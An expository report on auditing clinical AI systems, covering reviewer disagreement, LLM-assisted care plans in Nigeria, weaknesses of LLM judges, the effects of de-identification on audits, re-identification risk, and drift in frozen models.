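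Double reading can help distinguish these possibilities. If two doctors each have a sensitivity of 80%, are otherwise equally accurate, and make independent mistakes, the second would confirm about 52% of the first's flags of harm when the true rate is 6.2%, but only 15% when it is 1.1%. Raw agreement would differ much less, at 93% and 87%, while kappa would be 0.48 and 0.08. Anyone can check this in the published Kenyan ratings, although the result will be rough with only about 11 flags to confirm. The check will also make the flags look more accurate than they are if some harmless advice looks alarming to every doctor, because the readers would then agree on the same false alarms.

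Reviewer error distorts comparisons between two versions of a tool less than it distorts single rates. If the same reviewers judge both versions without knowing which is which, their false alarms mostly cancel out. The observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (*Se* + *Sp* − 1). With a sensitivity (*Se*) of 80% and a specificity (*Sp*) of 93%, a true fall in harm from 4% to 2% would appear as a fall from 9.9% to 8.5%. Both observed rates are far too high and the improvement looks too small, but its direction is correct.

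### Reviewers against doctors who examined the patient

Adding reviewers can average out individual mistakes, but not a mistake they all make because the record is misleading. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) looked for such mistakes at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, where 660 patients took part between January and May 2025.

Each patient first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma, who wrote a care plan and revised it after a language model commented on it. The researchers therefore had one plan written without AI and one written with it for each patient. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the AI's advice never affected anyone's care. Research staff also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to eligible patients with relevant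 symptoms. Later that day or the next, the physician reviewed the test results and rated both plans without being told which was which.

Until 25 February, a software error always showed the physicians the unassisted plan first. The researchers therefore used the physicians' ratings only for the 491 later patients, about 450 of whom had complete ratings.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported that the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little difference. They found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and the rate was 0.9 percentage points lower with the AI (95% interval from 4 points lower to 2 points higher). Plans made with the AI were slightly less likely to leave out a drug or an instruction the patient needed, but tests with no clinical use rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100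 patients.

Three academic doctors with postgraduate training in family and community medicine then reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, two doctors per patient. Their ratings and those of the on-site physicians for the same 59 patients are below.

| Judgement | Academic: without AI | Academic: change with AI | On-site: without AI | On-site: change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | 63.4% | −15.8 points | 93.2% | −3.6 points |
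| Short-term harm | 50.0% | −12.5 points | 90.5% | −5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 points | 47.1% | −6.5 points |
| Less harmful than the other plan | 12.6% | +25.4 points | 40.7% | −7.1 points |

All the changes that the academic reviewers saw were statistically significant and none of those the on-site physicians saw were, but with only 59 patients, this doesn't prove that the two groups differed. The gap between them is about 12 points on errors (95% interval roughly −1 to 25, treating the two sets of ratings as independent), and they nearly agree on long-term harm. The clearest difference is in which plan they preferred, with a gap of 32 points (interval about 6 to 59). Agreement on individual plans was also poor, with kappa between the on-site physician and each academic reviewer at most 0.06 for short-term harm and about 0.3 for long-term harm.

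The researchers chose the 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful, or because that rating changed sharply once the AI had helped. These patients were not typical, so the effect sizes don't apply to the other patients.

Laboratory tests don't depend on anyone's opinion. The next table shows how many patients with and without each condition would have been tested under each plan. It counts patients with no relevant symptoms as not having the condition.

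| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, tested: without AI / with AI / physician | 13 / 12 / 9 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 4 |
| Patients without the condition | 560 | 339 | 400 |
| Of these, tested: without AI / with AI / physician | 300 / 278 / 129 | 25 / 38 / 11 | 37 / 60 / 16 |

The AI led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests and more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions, and it found almost no additional patients who were ill. Treatment for the three conditions didn't measurably improve. Only one malaria patient lost a test, because the health worker misunderstood the AI's advice to make sure the test was positive before treating, and deleted the test but kept the drug.

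These results support the on-site physicians' view that the AI changed little, but also show that the physicians were a poor gold standard. The tests they ordered would have found only 16 of the 79 cases, fewer than the 19 that the health workers would have found without AI, though the physicians ordered far fewer tests. There were so few positive results, especially for malaria in the dry season, that the study could also have missed a modest improvement in detection.

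The academic reviewers were not obviously wrong. When the researchers read through the disagreements, they found that most seemed to involve patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI often led the health worker to act on it, and the academic reviewers gave this more credit than the physicians did. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, while the physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The researchers had told the model in its prompt that hypertension was a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition, yet in their sample response, about a patient with a painful leg, the model put blood pressure first. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide whether advice like that counts as good, because more information about the patient won't settle the question.

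The physicians were instructed in the questionnaire to judge each plan against their own diagnosis, so a sound plan that differed from theirs could count as an error. When they guessed which plan was AI-assisted, they were right 58% of the time, and they tended to rate a plan more highly if they thought AI had helped. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

In the Nigerian data, health workers did not prefer harmful advice, although the Kenyan audit's figures seemed to suggest that clinicians do. Abaluck and colleagues made the comparison fairer by counting only recommendations to change something. Health workers followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away, so they were poor at telling good advice from bad. These figures are approximate because another language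 model, GPT-5, sorted the recommendations.

### What nobody wrote down

A reviewer can only judge a plan against the facts in the record. If a health worker treats a patient for a sore throat and never asks about tiredness, the record will look coherent. Of the 49 Nigerian patients with anaemia, the health workers had planned a blood test for 4. Without the study's extra testing, most of the other 45 records would have contained no result that contradicted the plan, and reviewers could have agreed, with a kappa close to 1, that nothing was wrong.

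Even careful notes leave a lot out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was about 11 in one dataset and 7 in the other. In the first dataset, missing facts made up more than half of the discrepancies. A good note can be brief, so this is a strict test, but researchers often use these notes as the right answer when they score AI.

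Incomplete notes can also make care look worse than it was. The Kenyan reviewers rated 23% of clinicians' first notes as inadequate or in need of significant improvement. They found a safety concern in 14% of the notes they considered high quality and 63% of those they considered totally inadequate. Some patients with totally inadequate notes probably received bad care, but others probably received decent care that a busy clinician didn't write down.

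An AI system that reads the same note as the reviewer lacks the same information, so its advice can fit the record and still be wrong for the patient. To see how much the missing information mattered, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's and ran the model again. Recommendations about laboratory tests improved, as those that moved the plan towards the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient and those that moved it away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Recommendations about drugs hardly changed. Better notes would therefore have fixed only a small part of the problem, although the physician's notes were presumably incomplete too.

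The academic reviewers in Nigeria had more information than most auditors because they could read the physician's notes and all the test results. The Kenyan panel had only the treating clinician's record, so its findings are more reliable for faults visible on the page, such as a misread abbreviation or a wrong dose, than for missed diagnoses. Auditors could reduce the problem by letting reviewers answer "impossible to judge from this record" and by having a second clinician examine a small random sample of current patients. Examining patients would mean the audit was no longer purely retrospective, but a few hundred examinations could show how far to trust the rest of the audit.

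### Language models as judges

Machine labels can supplement a small number of human ones, as in prediction-powered inference, but how much they help depends on which mistakes the machine makes. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) reports one of the more favourable results, in which a language model that graded answers to questions about health records agreed with the majority of three physicians 96.2% of the time (kappa 0.911). The physicians' kappa with one another was 0.566.

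This doesn't show that the judge was better than a doctor, because a majority vote is more reliable than any one of its members. Suppose three doctors are each right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make independent mistakes. Any two of them would agree 74.5% of the time. A judge that was equally accurate, and whose mistakes were also independent, would agree with their majority 80.7% of the time. A fair test would compare how often the judge and a fourth doctor each agree with the majority. The researchers also chose their sample to include plenty of each type of error, so the 96.2% may not hold where errors are rare.

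Agreement with clinicians is most misleading when errors are rare. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which a judge agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes but misses all five unsafe ones. They also cite an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system in which judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale but, when asked for a simple pass or fail, passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians considered unsafe. In an audit of three commercial AI note-takers, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Auditors therefore need to freeze the judge's prompt as much as the audited system's.

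Machine judges are particularly bad at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and tested eight judge designs on them. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time. When it was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. Rewording the prompt or voting across several runs didn't solve the problem. Physicians don't seem to share this weakness, since in another study that Fox and colleagues cite, they caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

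The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The more sensitive of two versions caught 36.9% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of those that didn't. In 1,000 notes of which 78 had an omission, it would catch 29 of the 78 and raise 57 false alarms. That could help decide which notes a doctor should read first, but it can't replace the doctor.

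Many of the harmful replies in the Kenyan audit left out an important possible diagnosis. A transcript would not be enough to judge such omissions, because the missing diagnoses are ones a good doctor would have considered, even if nobody mentioned them. A judge would need a list of diagnoses to check for, written or approved by an expert.

Agreement on severity is easier to improve. Two models that graded how much each omitted detail mattered had a kappa of only 0.177 without written instructions. A different pair, given a rubric, reached 0.662. Fox and colleagues note that the pairs of models and the sets of details differed, so the rubric may not account for all of the increase.

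A judge's accuracy figures are meaningless if they are calculated without its output. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) audited a system for Japanese care notes in which software had planted errors to test a judge. Human reviewers confirmed 22 of the planted errors, rejected 9 and added 79 that they found themselves. From these counts, the scoring program calculated a precision (PPV) of 22/31, or 0.710, and a recall (sensitivity) of 22/101, or 0.218. But nobody had stored any output from the judge. The reviewers had been checking the planted errors, so both scores would have been the same whether the judge found every error or none.

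To prevent this, Chang and Zhu want developers to keep four separate records: the errors they planted, the errors the judge reported, which of those reports humans confirmed or rejected, and the errors humans found on their own. Nobody should publish a judge's precision or recall unless its version was fixed, it had no access to the record of planted errors, and the test cases were different from those used to tune its prompt. Recall also requires a documented search for errors the judge missed. The program they audited returned a score of 1.0 when there was nothing to count, so an untested judge could appear perfect.

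An auditor should also ask whether the developer has already used the same judge. If a company tries many prompts and keeps the one that a judge scores highest, the remaining errors will tend to be those the judge misses, and an audit with that judge will miss them again. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a prompt that reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge and by 13.1 points according to a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They recommend comparing the old and new versions on cases not used in the tuning, with assessors who don't know which version they are reading or how the judge scored it.

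## What removing protected health information does to the results

Clinical notes already leave out much of what happened, and de-identification removes more. How much more depends on which legal route the hospital chooses and whether the records have to leave the hospital.

### What the law requires

HIPAA provides two ways to de-identify patients' records so that it no longer protects them. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. According to guidance from HHS, the US health department, these include names, phone numbers, record numbers, every part of a date except the year, and any place smaller than a state. The first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Ages over 89 become "90 or older". The hospital must also not know that anyone could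 identify a patient from what remains, so a note that mentions a patient's past job as president of the state university doesn't qualify.

Under Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical training examines the data, concludes that the recipient has only a "very small" chance of identifying anyone, and documents why. HHS doesn't define "very small" numerically. The expert can leave in details that Safe Harbor removes, such as the month of a visit, if other changes keep the risk low. Some experts give their certificates an expiry date, because computers improve and more personal data become public.

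A limited data set can keep more detail, including full dates, cities and ZIP codes. East Carolina University's *NIH defined limited data sets and DUA* (2019) describes it as PHI without 16 categories of direct identifier. A hospital can share it for research, public health or health care operations if the recipient signs a data use agreement. The agreement is necessary because patients could still be re-identified. HHS cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents, compared with about 0.04% for year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code.

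A hospital that audits its own software may not need any of these routes. HIPAA lets it use identifiable records for its own health care operations, including quality assessment, as long as the main purpose isn't to produce generalisable knowledge. It can also contract with an outside company, called a "business associate", to handle identifiable records on its behalf. HHS gives the example of a business associate that converts patients' addresses into the county data a researcher needs.

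A "no PHI" rule therefore often restricts only what leaves the hospital, not what its staff may examine there. An internal team that deletes every date before starting work limits how many people see patients' details, but it also gives up information it could legally have used.

HIPAA allows a hospital to give each de-identified record a code that leads back to the patient, as long as the hospital doesn't derive the code from the patient's details or disclose how to reverse it. An audit needs something like this so that somebody can find the patient if a reviewer discovers a dangerous error.

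In the US, the Privacy Rule stops restricting coded records once they meet either of its de-identification standards, even though the hospital can still use the key to trace them to patients. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), such records are only pseudonymised, and they remain personal data at least for anyone who can get hold of the key. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) explain in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* that research on health data requires a lawful basis, an additional condition for sensitive data, and safeguards. Pseudonymisation is one of those safeguards, so researchers who use it must still meet the other requirements.

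### What each removal costs an audit

When dates are reduced to the year, auditors of a three-month record can't compare July with September, measure label lag, or tell whether a sepsis alert came before or after the antibiotics. An alert that sounds an hour after treatment begins helps nobody, but in undated records it looks like a success. Images can lose their dates too. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) explains that DICOM, the standard format for medical images, specifies removing all dates and times by default, with named options to keep or modify them.

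Some researchers keep dates because they consider the loss from removing them too great. *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* describes a Japanese framework for hospital notes that masks names and places but keeps calendar dates, because its users need to know when treatments began and in what order. For *De-identification of primary care electronic medical records free-text data in Ontario, Canada*, researchers turned off date removal in their software so they could link family doctors' notes to hospital admissions.

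Without clinic locations, auditors can't distinguish a system that performs slightly badly everywhere from one that performs terribly at a single clinic. Arbitrary labels such as "clinic 7" let auditors compare clinics, but they don't give reviewers the local knowledge they need. For example, a reviewer who didn't know that the patient lived in Nairobi might well have missed AI Consult's mistake about oxygen saturation and altitude. Reviewers also need to know the season, because a malaria test that makes sense in the rainy season may waste money in the dry season.

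Occupation and exact age can also matter. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, a review, lists occupation among the useful facts that de-identified reports lose. A doctor would want to know that a patient with a chronic cough used to be a miner. Hellemans and colleagues warn against reducing a two-month-old baby's age to "0 years", because a paediatrician needs the months. Safe Harbor doesn't require this, so the loss would come from the de-identification software.

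Auditors also need to know which records belong to the same patient. If every visit gets a new random number, a child who returns three days later with pneumonia looks like a different child, and the audit loses the best evidence that the original advice was wrong. *Protecting patient privacy when sharing patient-level data from clinical trials* recommends giving each patient one new random code across all datasets, then storing the key securely or destroying it. Destroying the key protects patients more, but then nobody can add their later outcomes. Penda's search for actual harm, for example, required linking the study records back to the patients' files.

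Software can produce consistent codes without storing a key for each patient. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) describes a Stanford tool that calculates each replacement from the original value and a secret key, so the same name or number always gets the same replacement. In the paper's tests, no two eight-digit numbers got the same replacement. However, more than a third of numbers with three to five digits shared a replacement with another number, so an audit of a small clinic with short patient numbers could merge different people's records. To protect privacy, the hospital can also change the secret key between releases so that no one can link them, but then auditors can't follow patients from one release to the next.

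### Shifted dates and relative days

Date shifting changes the actual dates but preserves the intervals between events in a patient's record. The software picks a random number of days for each patient and adds it to every date in that patient's record. In an example from Posada and colleagues, a patient seen on 15 March 2023 gets a follow-up call on 29 March. A shift of ten days turns these into 25 March and 8 April, which are still 14 days apart. Auditors can also receive relative days, where the first visit is day 0 and the call is day 14.

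| What the auditors receive | Order of events and label lag | Monthly trend | Season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years only | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Days since the patient's first visit | Kept, to the nearest day | Lost | Lost |
| Dates shifted by up to 180 days, differently for each patient | Kept | Blurred | Blurred |
| Days since the first visit, plus the month of that visit | Kept, to the nearest day | Kept | Kept |

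The option in the last row doesn't satisfy Safe Harbor, because a month is part of a date. A hospital would need an expert's approval or a data use agreement.

Shifting the dates in patient records can hide the sudden changes in performance that an auditor is looking for. TIDE 2.0 moves each patient's dates by between 3 and 180 days in either direction, so three months of consultations would be spread over about fifteen months. Suppose that, in a longer series, a software update raises the rate of harmful advice from 4% to 12% overnight. After shifting, the rate would appear to climb by about 0.7 percentage points a month for a year, which looks more like slow drift than the effect of a bad update.

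*A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* describes emergency visit data that the researchers first received with altered dates. The alterations smoothed out the start of an outbreak and erased the usual difference between Mondays and other days. The researchers asked for the true dates and received them, with extra security measures.

*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* describes one of the most widely used sets of hospital records. De-identification moved each patient's stay to some point between 2100 and 2200 but preserved the time of day, the day of the week and the approximate season. Researchers can study the order of events within a stay, but they can't tell from the dates whether care or software changed from one year to the next. Patients over 89 appear to be more than 300 years old, so including their recorded ages inflates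 the average.

Relative days don't show the order of events within a day. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used de-identified records to replay hospital admissions to AI systems one step at a time. For their Chinese hospital cases, they worked out the day each piece of information became available. When they were unsure, they used the latest plausible day, so that any mistake would delay information instead of revealing it early. This is sensible, but a model that gets a test result late may look slower or less safe than it would have been on the ward.

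The best remedy is usually to do the calculations before removing the dates. Hospital staff can add columns for the hours between an alert and the first antibiotic, whether the patient returned within a week, and which version of the software was running, then delete the dates while losing very little information. This only works if the auditors decide in advance what they want to know.

### Redacted text is a different input

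De-identification causes a further problem if auditors run the model again instead of using logged outputs. In an example from *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), a patient visits a doctor on 30 July 2026 and has a follow-up appointment due on 15 September. When the model processes the original note on 13 August, the appointment is still a month away. De-identification then moves every date back by 3,328 days, which puts the appointment in August 2017. This preserves the order and spacing of the dates, but a model with access to today's date may treat the appointment as one the patient missed nine years ago.

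Limiting the date shift to 27 days keeps the appointment in the future but weakens privacy somewhat. Another remedy is to shift the current date supplied to the model by the same amount. Neither restores a drug name that the software removed by mistake, or a place name from which the model could infer which diseases were common locally.

The Kenyan audit largely avoided this problem because the live model also received only de-identified details. A hospital whose live system reads full notes should run any replay on its own computers with the original text.

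### When the software removes clinical facts

Most hospitals have too many notes to redact by hand, so they use software, which also removes text it shouldn't. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) ran several tools on 204 Canadian referral letters and 2,000 American discharge summaries, with realistic fake identifiers in place of the real ones. For each of three tools on each set of records, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 wrong redactions and decided whether each had changed clinically relevant information. The share of redactions that did so ranged from 3% to 89%, depending on the tool and the set of records.

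That range is a poor measure of how badly each tool damages a note, because some tools make far more wrong redactions than others. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the damage, which is the share multiplied by the number of wrong redactions. The counts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Records and tool | Wrong redactions per record | Share that changed clinical information | Clinical changes per record |
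|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: Llama 3.3 | 12 | 18% | 2 |
| Letters: Deidentify (modified) | 91 | 4% | 4 |
| Letters: ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 145 | 3% | 4 |
| Summaries: ClinicalBERT | 8 | 53% | 4 |
| Summaries: Llama 3.3 | 25 | 50% | 13 |
| Summaries: Deidentify | 16 | 89% | 14 |

Llama had the worst percentage on the letters but probably did the least damage, because the other tools removed much more text, although a lot of it was clinically unimportant. Clinic details didn't count as identifying in the study, for instance, so removing them was an error but a fairly harmless one. When a redaction changed clinical information, physicians considered the change serious 68% to 87% of the time, depending on the tool and the records.

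*Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, scored 14 tools on the share of sentences whose clinical content survived. Eleven scored 0.99, two large language models scored 0.98, and Presidio, a widely used free tool, scored 0.89. These scores are less reassuring than they seem, because a note contains many sentences. If damage is spread at random, a tool that scores 0.99 has about a one in four chance of damaging at least one sentence in a 30-sentence note. At 0.89, damage is almost certain. A language model calculated the scores, and in the earlier study its scores for discharge summaries correlated only moderately with people's judgements (0.40).

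De-identification can make good advice look bad. Suppose a patient takes warfarin and AI Consult warns about an interaction with it, but the de-identification software deletes "warfarin" from the note and not from the reply. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the model had invented the drug. When harm is rare, even a few such mistakes would noticeably inflate the reported rate.

Replacing identifiers with realistic substitutes, as TIDE 2.0 does, makes it harder to spot text that was replaced by mistake. A reviewer who sees a blank knows something is missing. If the software replaces the "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" with another surname, the reviewer may think it is a disease they haven't heard of. Auditors should therefore have someone with access to the originals compare a random sample of notes before and after de-identification, and should always check the notes behind apparent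 hallucinations.

### Masking details and dropping records

Masking a detail makes a case harder to judge, but dropping a record removes the case from the audit. HHS allows an expert to delete a record that is too distinctive. Hospitals may also drop a record because software cannot read a scanned letter, and a cautious hospital may discard any record in which a final check finds a leftover name.

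Suppose privacy filters drop 15% of records. The system made errors in 12% of those cases and in 5% of the rest. The audit sees only the rest and reports 5%, but the true rate is

0.15 × 12% + 0.85 × 5% = 6.05%

The auditors don't know the 12% error rate among the dropped records. If they know nothing about those records, which make up 15% of the total, the true error rate could be as low as 0.85 × 5% = 4.25%, if none of them contained an error, or as high as 4.25% + 15% = 19.25%, if all of them did. Labelling more of the remaining records doesn't narrow this range. Weighting doesn't help either, unless the auditors assume that the dropped records resemble some of those they kept.

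Removing the records most likely to identify someone can skew the results, because those records are unusual. A patient who is very old, or who has a rare disease or a long and complicated history, is easier to recognise and may also be harder for the system to advise on. Zambare and colleagues tested de-identification models on Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish, French and Bengali names, and found that the models performed substantially worse on identifiers from naming traditions they weren't trained on. If a hospital discards every record with a leftover name, it may therefore discard more records from some ethnic groups than from others.

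The hospital can remove most of this uncertainty without exporting anything by having its own staff review a random sample of the dropped records. If they check 200 and find errors in 12%, the 95% interval for the dropped group's error rate is roughly 7.5% to 16.5%. Because that group makes up only 15% of cases, this adds an uncertainty of about 0.7 percentage points either way to the overall error rate. The range 
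would shrink from 15 points to about 1.4, ignoring sampling error in the rest of the audit.

At a minimum, an audit should publish how many records it dropped at each stage and why. Penda's 2025 rollout study excluded 22% of eligible visits because consent forms were missing. With no information about those visits, the possible values for any rate across all eligible visits would span 22 percentage points.

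### How well de-identification protects patients

These losses are harder to accept because de-identified records are not fully anonymous. HHS acknowledges that both of HIPAA's de-identification methods leave a very small risk that patients could be identified. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, argue that language models have made Safe Harbor inadequate, because the medical content of a note can itself reveal who the patient is.

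Researchers tried to re-identify patients from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. After removing identifiers with a standard tool, they trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, insurance type and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, plus the year and month of the note. They then searched a database for patients who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

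At best, the attack had a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient, about 37 times the 0.0091% for an attacker who guessed the most common value of each fact. The model identified sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. For borough, its AUROC was 0.78 on de-identified notes and 0.83 on the originals, so removing the identifiers hid little about where patients lived. With the diagnosis alone, the AUROC was 0.59, slightly better than chance.

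The experiment shows that de-identified notes leak information, but 0.34% isn't a general estimate of the risk. The attacker could train on notes from the same hospital, with the correct answers, and had a database that contained every patient. The risk also depends on the size of the database. In one ten times as large, about ten times as many people would match the same six facts, and the chance of picking the right one would fall to about 0.03%. The 0.34% therefore can't be applied to the US urban population, as Jiang and colleagues do to estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. A real attacker might not pick at random, though, and Jiang and colleagues consider their figure conservative because someone could narrow the group using social media or news reports.

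Shifted dates can also reveal information about the real ones. Hellemans and colleagues found that clinicians at a Belgian hospital had written 91.4% of 4,770 notes between Monday and Friday. If a clinic closes at weekends and a patient has ten visits spread randomly over the working week, an attacker can try moving all the shifted dates back by zero to six days and reject any choice that puts a visit on a weekend. In nearly four out of five such cases, only one choice remains. For a tool with TIDE 2.0's range, that cuts the number of possible shifts from 356 to about 51, and public holidays could reduce it further.

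Hellemans and colleagues recommend shifting dates by more than a year in either direction where possible. Shifting by whole weeks preserves the weekday pattern for analysts, but it also lets an attacker see that pattern without having to infer it.

The intervals that make shifted dates useful can also help identify patients. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) examined records in which dates had been shifted by up to 14 days, and found more than 55,000 women whose year of birth and pattern of childbirths matched nobody else in the data. More than 9,000 were still unique when allowing for shifts of up to 90 days. To identify one of these women, an attacker would also need to know when she had her children, which relatives and colleagues often know.

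Other evidence suggests that careful de-identification works well. Hellemans and colleagues cite an outside audit of the system at the University of California, San Francisco, which has given more than 600 researchers access to over 130 million notes. The auditors found no leftover identifiers other than dates, and estimated that shifted dates put fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk. The risk also depends on who receives the data. Sharing records with a panel of doctors bound by confidentiality agreements, like the Kenyan one, is much less risky than releasing a file that anyone can download.

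### Exporting records or exporting results

People who favour exporting de-identified records argue that this lets outsiders check the whole audit. A second panel can read the same advice and judge whether it was harmful, and researchers can test questions that the original auditors never considered. People who favour keeping the data in place reply that exported records are less useful and less safe, and that nobody can recall a leaked file.

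In an on-site evaluation, the evaluators write the analysis code, test it on invented records, and give it to the hospital, which runs it on real records and returns only the results. Hellemans and colleagues did something similar when they tested their de-identification software on 100 notes from a Belgian general practice. The software ran on an isolated machine, and only aggregate results were shared.

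A federated evaluation tests the system separately at several hospitals and combines the results. For simple measures such as sensitivity, the hospitals only need to send counts. If one hospital's system caught 40 of 50 sepsis cases and another's caught 30 of 100, the combined sensitivity is 70/150, or 47%. Averaging the two percentages would wrongly give 55%. Each hospital's own AUROC isn't enough to calculate the combined AUROC, which also depends on comparing patients at one hospital with patients at another. The hospitals therefore also have to share how many patients with and without the condition received each score.

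Even counts can reveal information about individuals. If a table shows one patient over 90 at a small clinic and one harmful error in the same row, that patient's neighbours could work out who was affected. Hospitals can merge or withhold small groups, but the results for those groups are often the most important to report.

Keeping data in place can also restrict which systems researchers can test. Chen, Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on records from a Chinese hospital, but the terms for MIMIC-IV, a later version of the American database, limited them to models on their own computers. Among cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55% at the Chinese hospital and 76% in MIMIC-IV included a potentially harmful decision along the way. Since the two figures cover different sets of AI systems, the gap doesn't show that the American cases were harder.

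The biggest drawback of exporting only results is that outsiders have to trust whoever produced them. They can check that 115 out of 1,469 is 7.8%, but not whether the 115 replies were harmful, whether the sample was random, or whether someone removed embarrassing cases before running the code. They are also unlikely to discover a fault that nobody thought to count. For example, somebody had to read AI Consult's reply to find that it had misread "FGC", which a table of error rates would not have revealed.

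Some of this trust is avoidable. Before the review starts, the hospital can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the snapshot, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single record. An outside statistician can choose the random sample by record number without seeing any patient's details. Independent doctors can visit the hospital under a confidentiality agreement and re-read a few hundred cases with the dates and places intact. None of these steps proves that the snapshot was complete when the hospital fingerprinted it, so a visitor also needs to compare the snapshot with the system's usage logs.

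A hospital that wants to know whether its own software is safe is usually better off keeping the data in place, because it needs the details and has little reason to deceive itself. The case for letting outsiders read the records is much stronger when a company uses an audit to sell its product. Privacy research is also hard for outsiders to check. Jiang and colleagues published their code but could not release their notes, even in de-identified form, so outsiders can't check the 0.34% figure against the records that produced it.

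## Whether a frozen model keeps performing as it did

An accurate audit of last summer's records can be a poor guide to how a model performs this spring, even if the software hasn't changed. A frozen model responds to the same inputs in the same way, apart from the random variation built into many language models. If its performance changes, it is because the patients, the records or the standard people use to judge it have changed.

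### How an unchanged model gets worse

The simplest reason a frozen model's performance changes is that the patients change. Suppose a system makes errors in 4% of easy cases and 12% of hard ones. If 20% of cases are hard, its overall error rate is 5.6%. If a nearby clinic closes and the hard share rises to 50%, the error rate becomes 8%, although the system handles each kind of case exactly as well as before. Auditors who record which cases are hard can recalculate the new rate using the old share of hard cases, get 5.6%, and conclude that the change in patients explains the rise, though the clinic using the system still has to deal with the extra errors.

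Recording habits change too. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, trained models on records up to a given year and tested them on every later year. In 1988, the registry that supplied the US lung cancer data added fields describing the spread of the disease, and it dropped them in 2003. Accuracy jumped when the fields appeared, and many models got sharply worse when they disappeared. Models trained partly on records from before 1988 declined less, probably because they had also learned to predict without those fields.

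Sometimes a field is still recorded but arrives too late for the model to use. If a laboratory starts taking four hours to report a result instead of two, a sepsis model that runs in the third hour runs without that result. The result eventually appears in the record, so auditors who rerun the model on the finished record will not see the problem. They need a log of the inputs the model received when it ran.

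The definition of the right answer can also change. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored one frozen model on the same 198,494 hospital visits using three established definitions. Its AUROC was 0.94 by a definition based on US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 by the one most common in research, and 0.85 by one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital that switched from the first to the last between two audits would see the AUROC fall by 0.09, even with the same model and patients. The standard for judging written advice can change too. If a health ministry replaced its recommended malaria drug, a frozen language model might keep recommending the old one, and reviewers would start to object to advice they had accepted a month earlier.

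Some drift is easy to repair. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care patients in the Polish region of Silesia from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, predictions become too high or too low overall, but the model still weighs patients' characteristics correctly, so analysts only need to reset the baseline risk. In structural drift, the weights are wrong and analysts have to refit the model. Of 37 adjusted associations between patients' characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between earlier and later years. The model still ranked patients well and showed only level drift, because the changes partly cancelled out.

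### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a deployed prediction model is weak evidence about whether models get worse over time. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. An external evaluation in 2021 found that it ranked patients poorly and estimated their risks badly. Results from other evaluations varied widely, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

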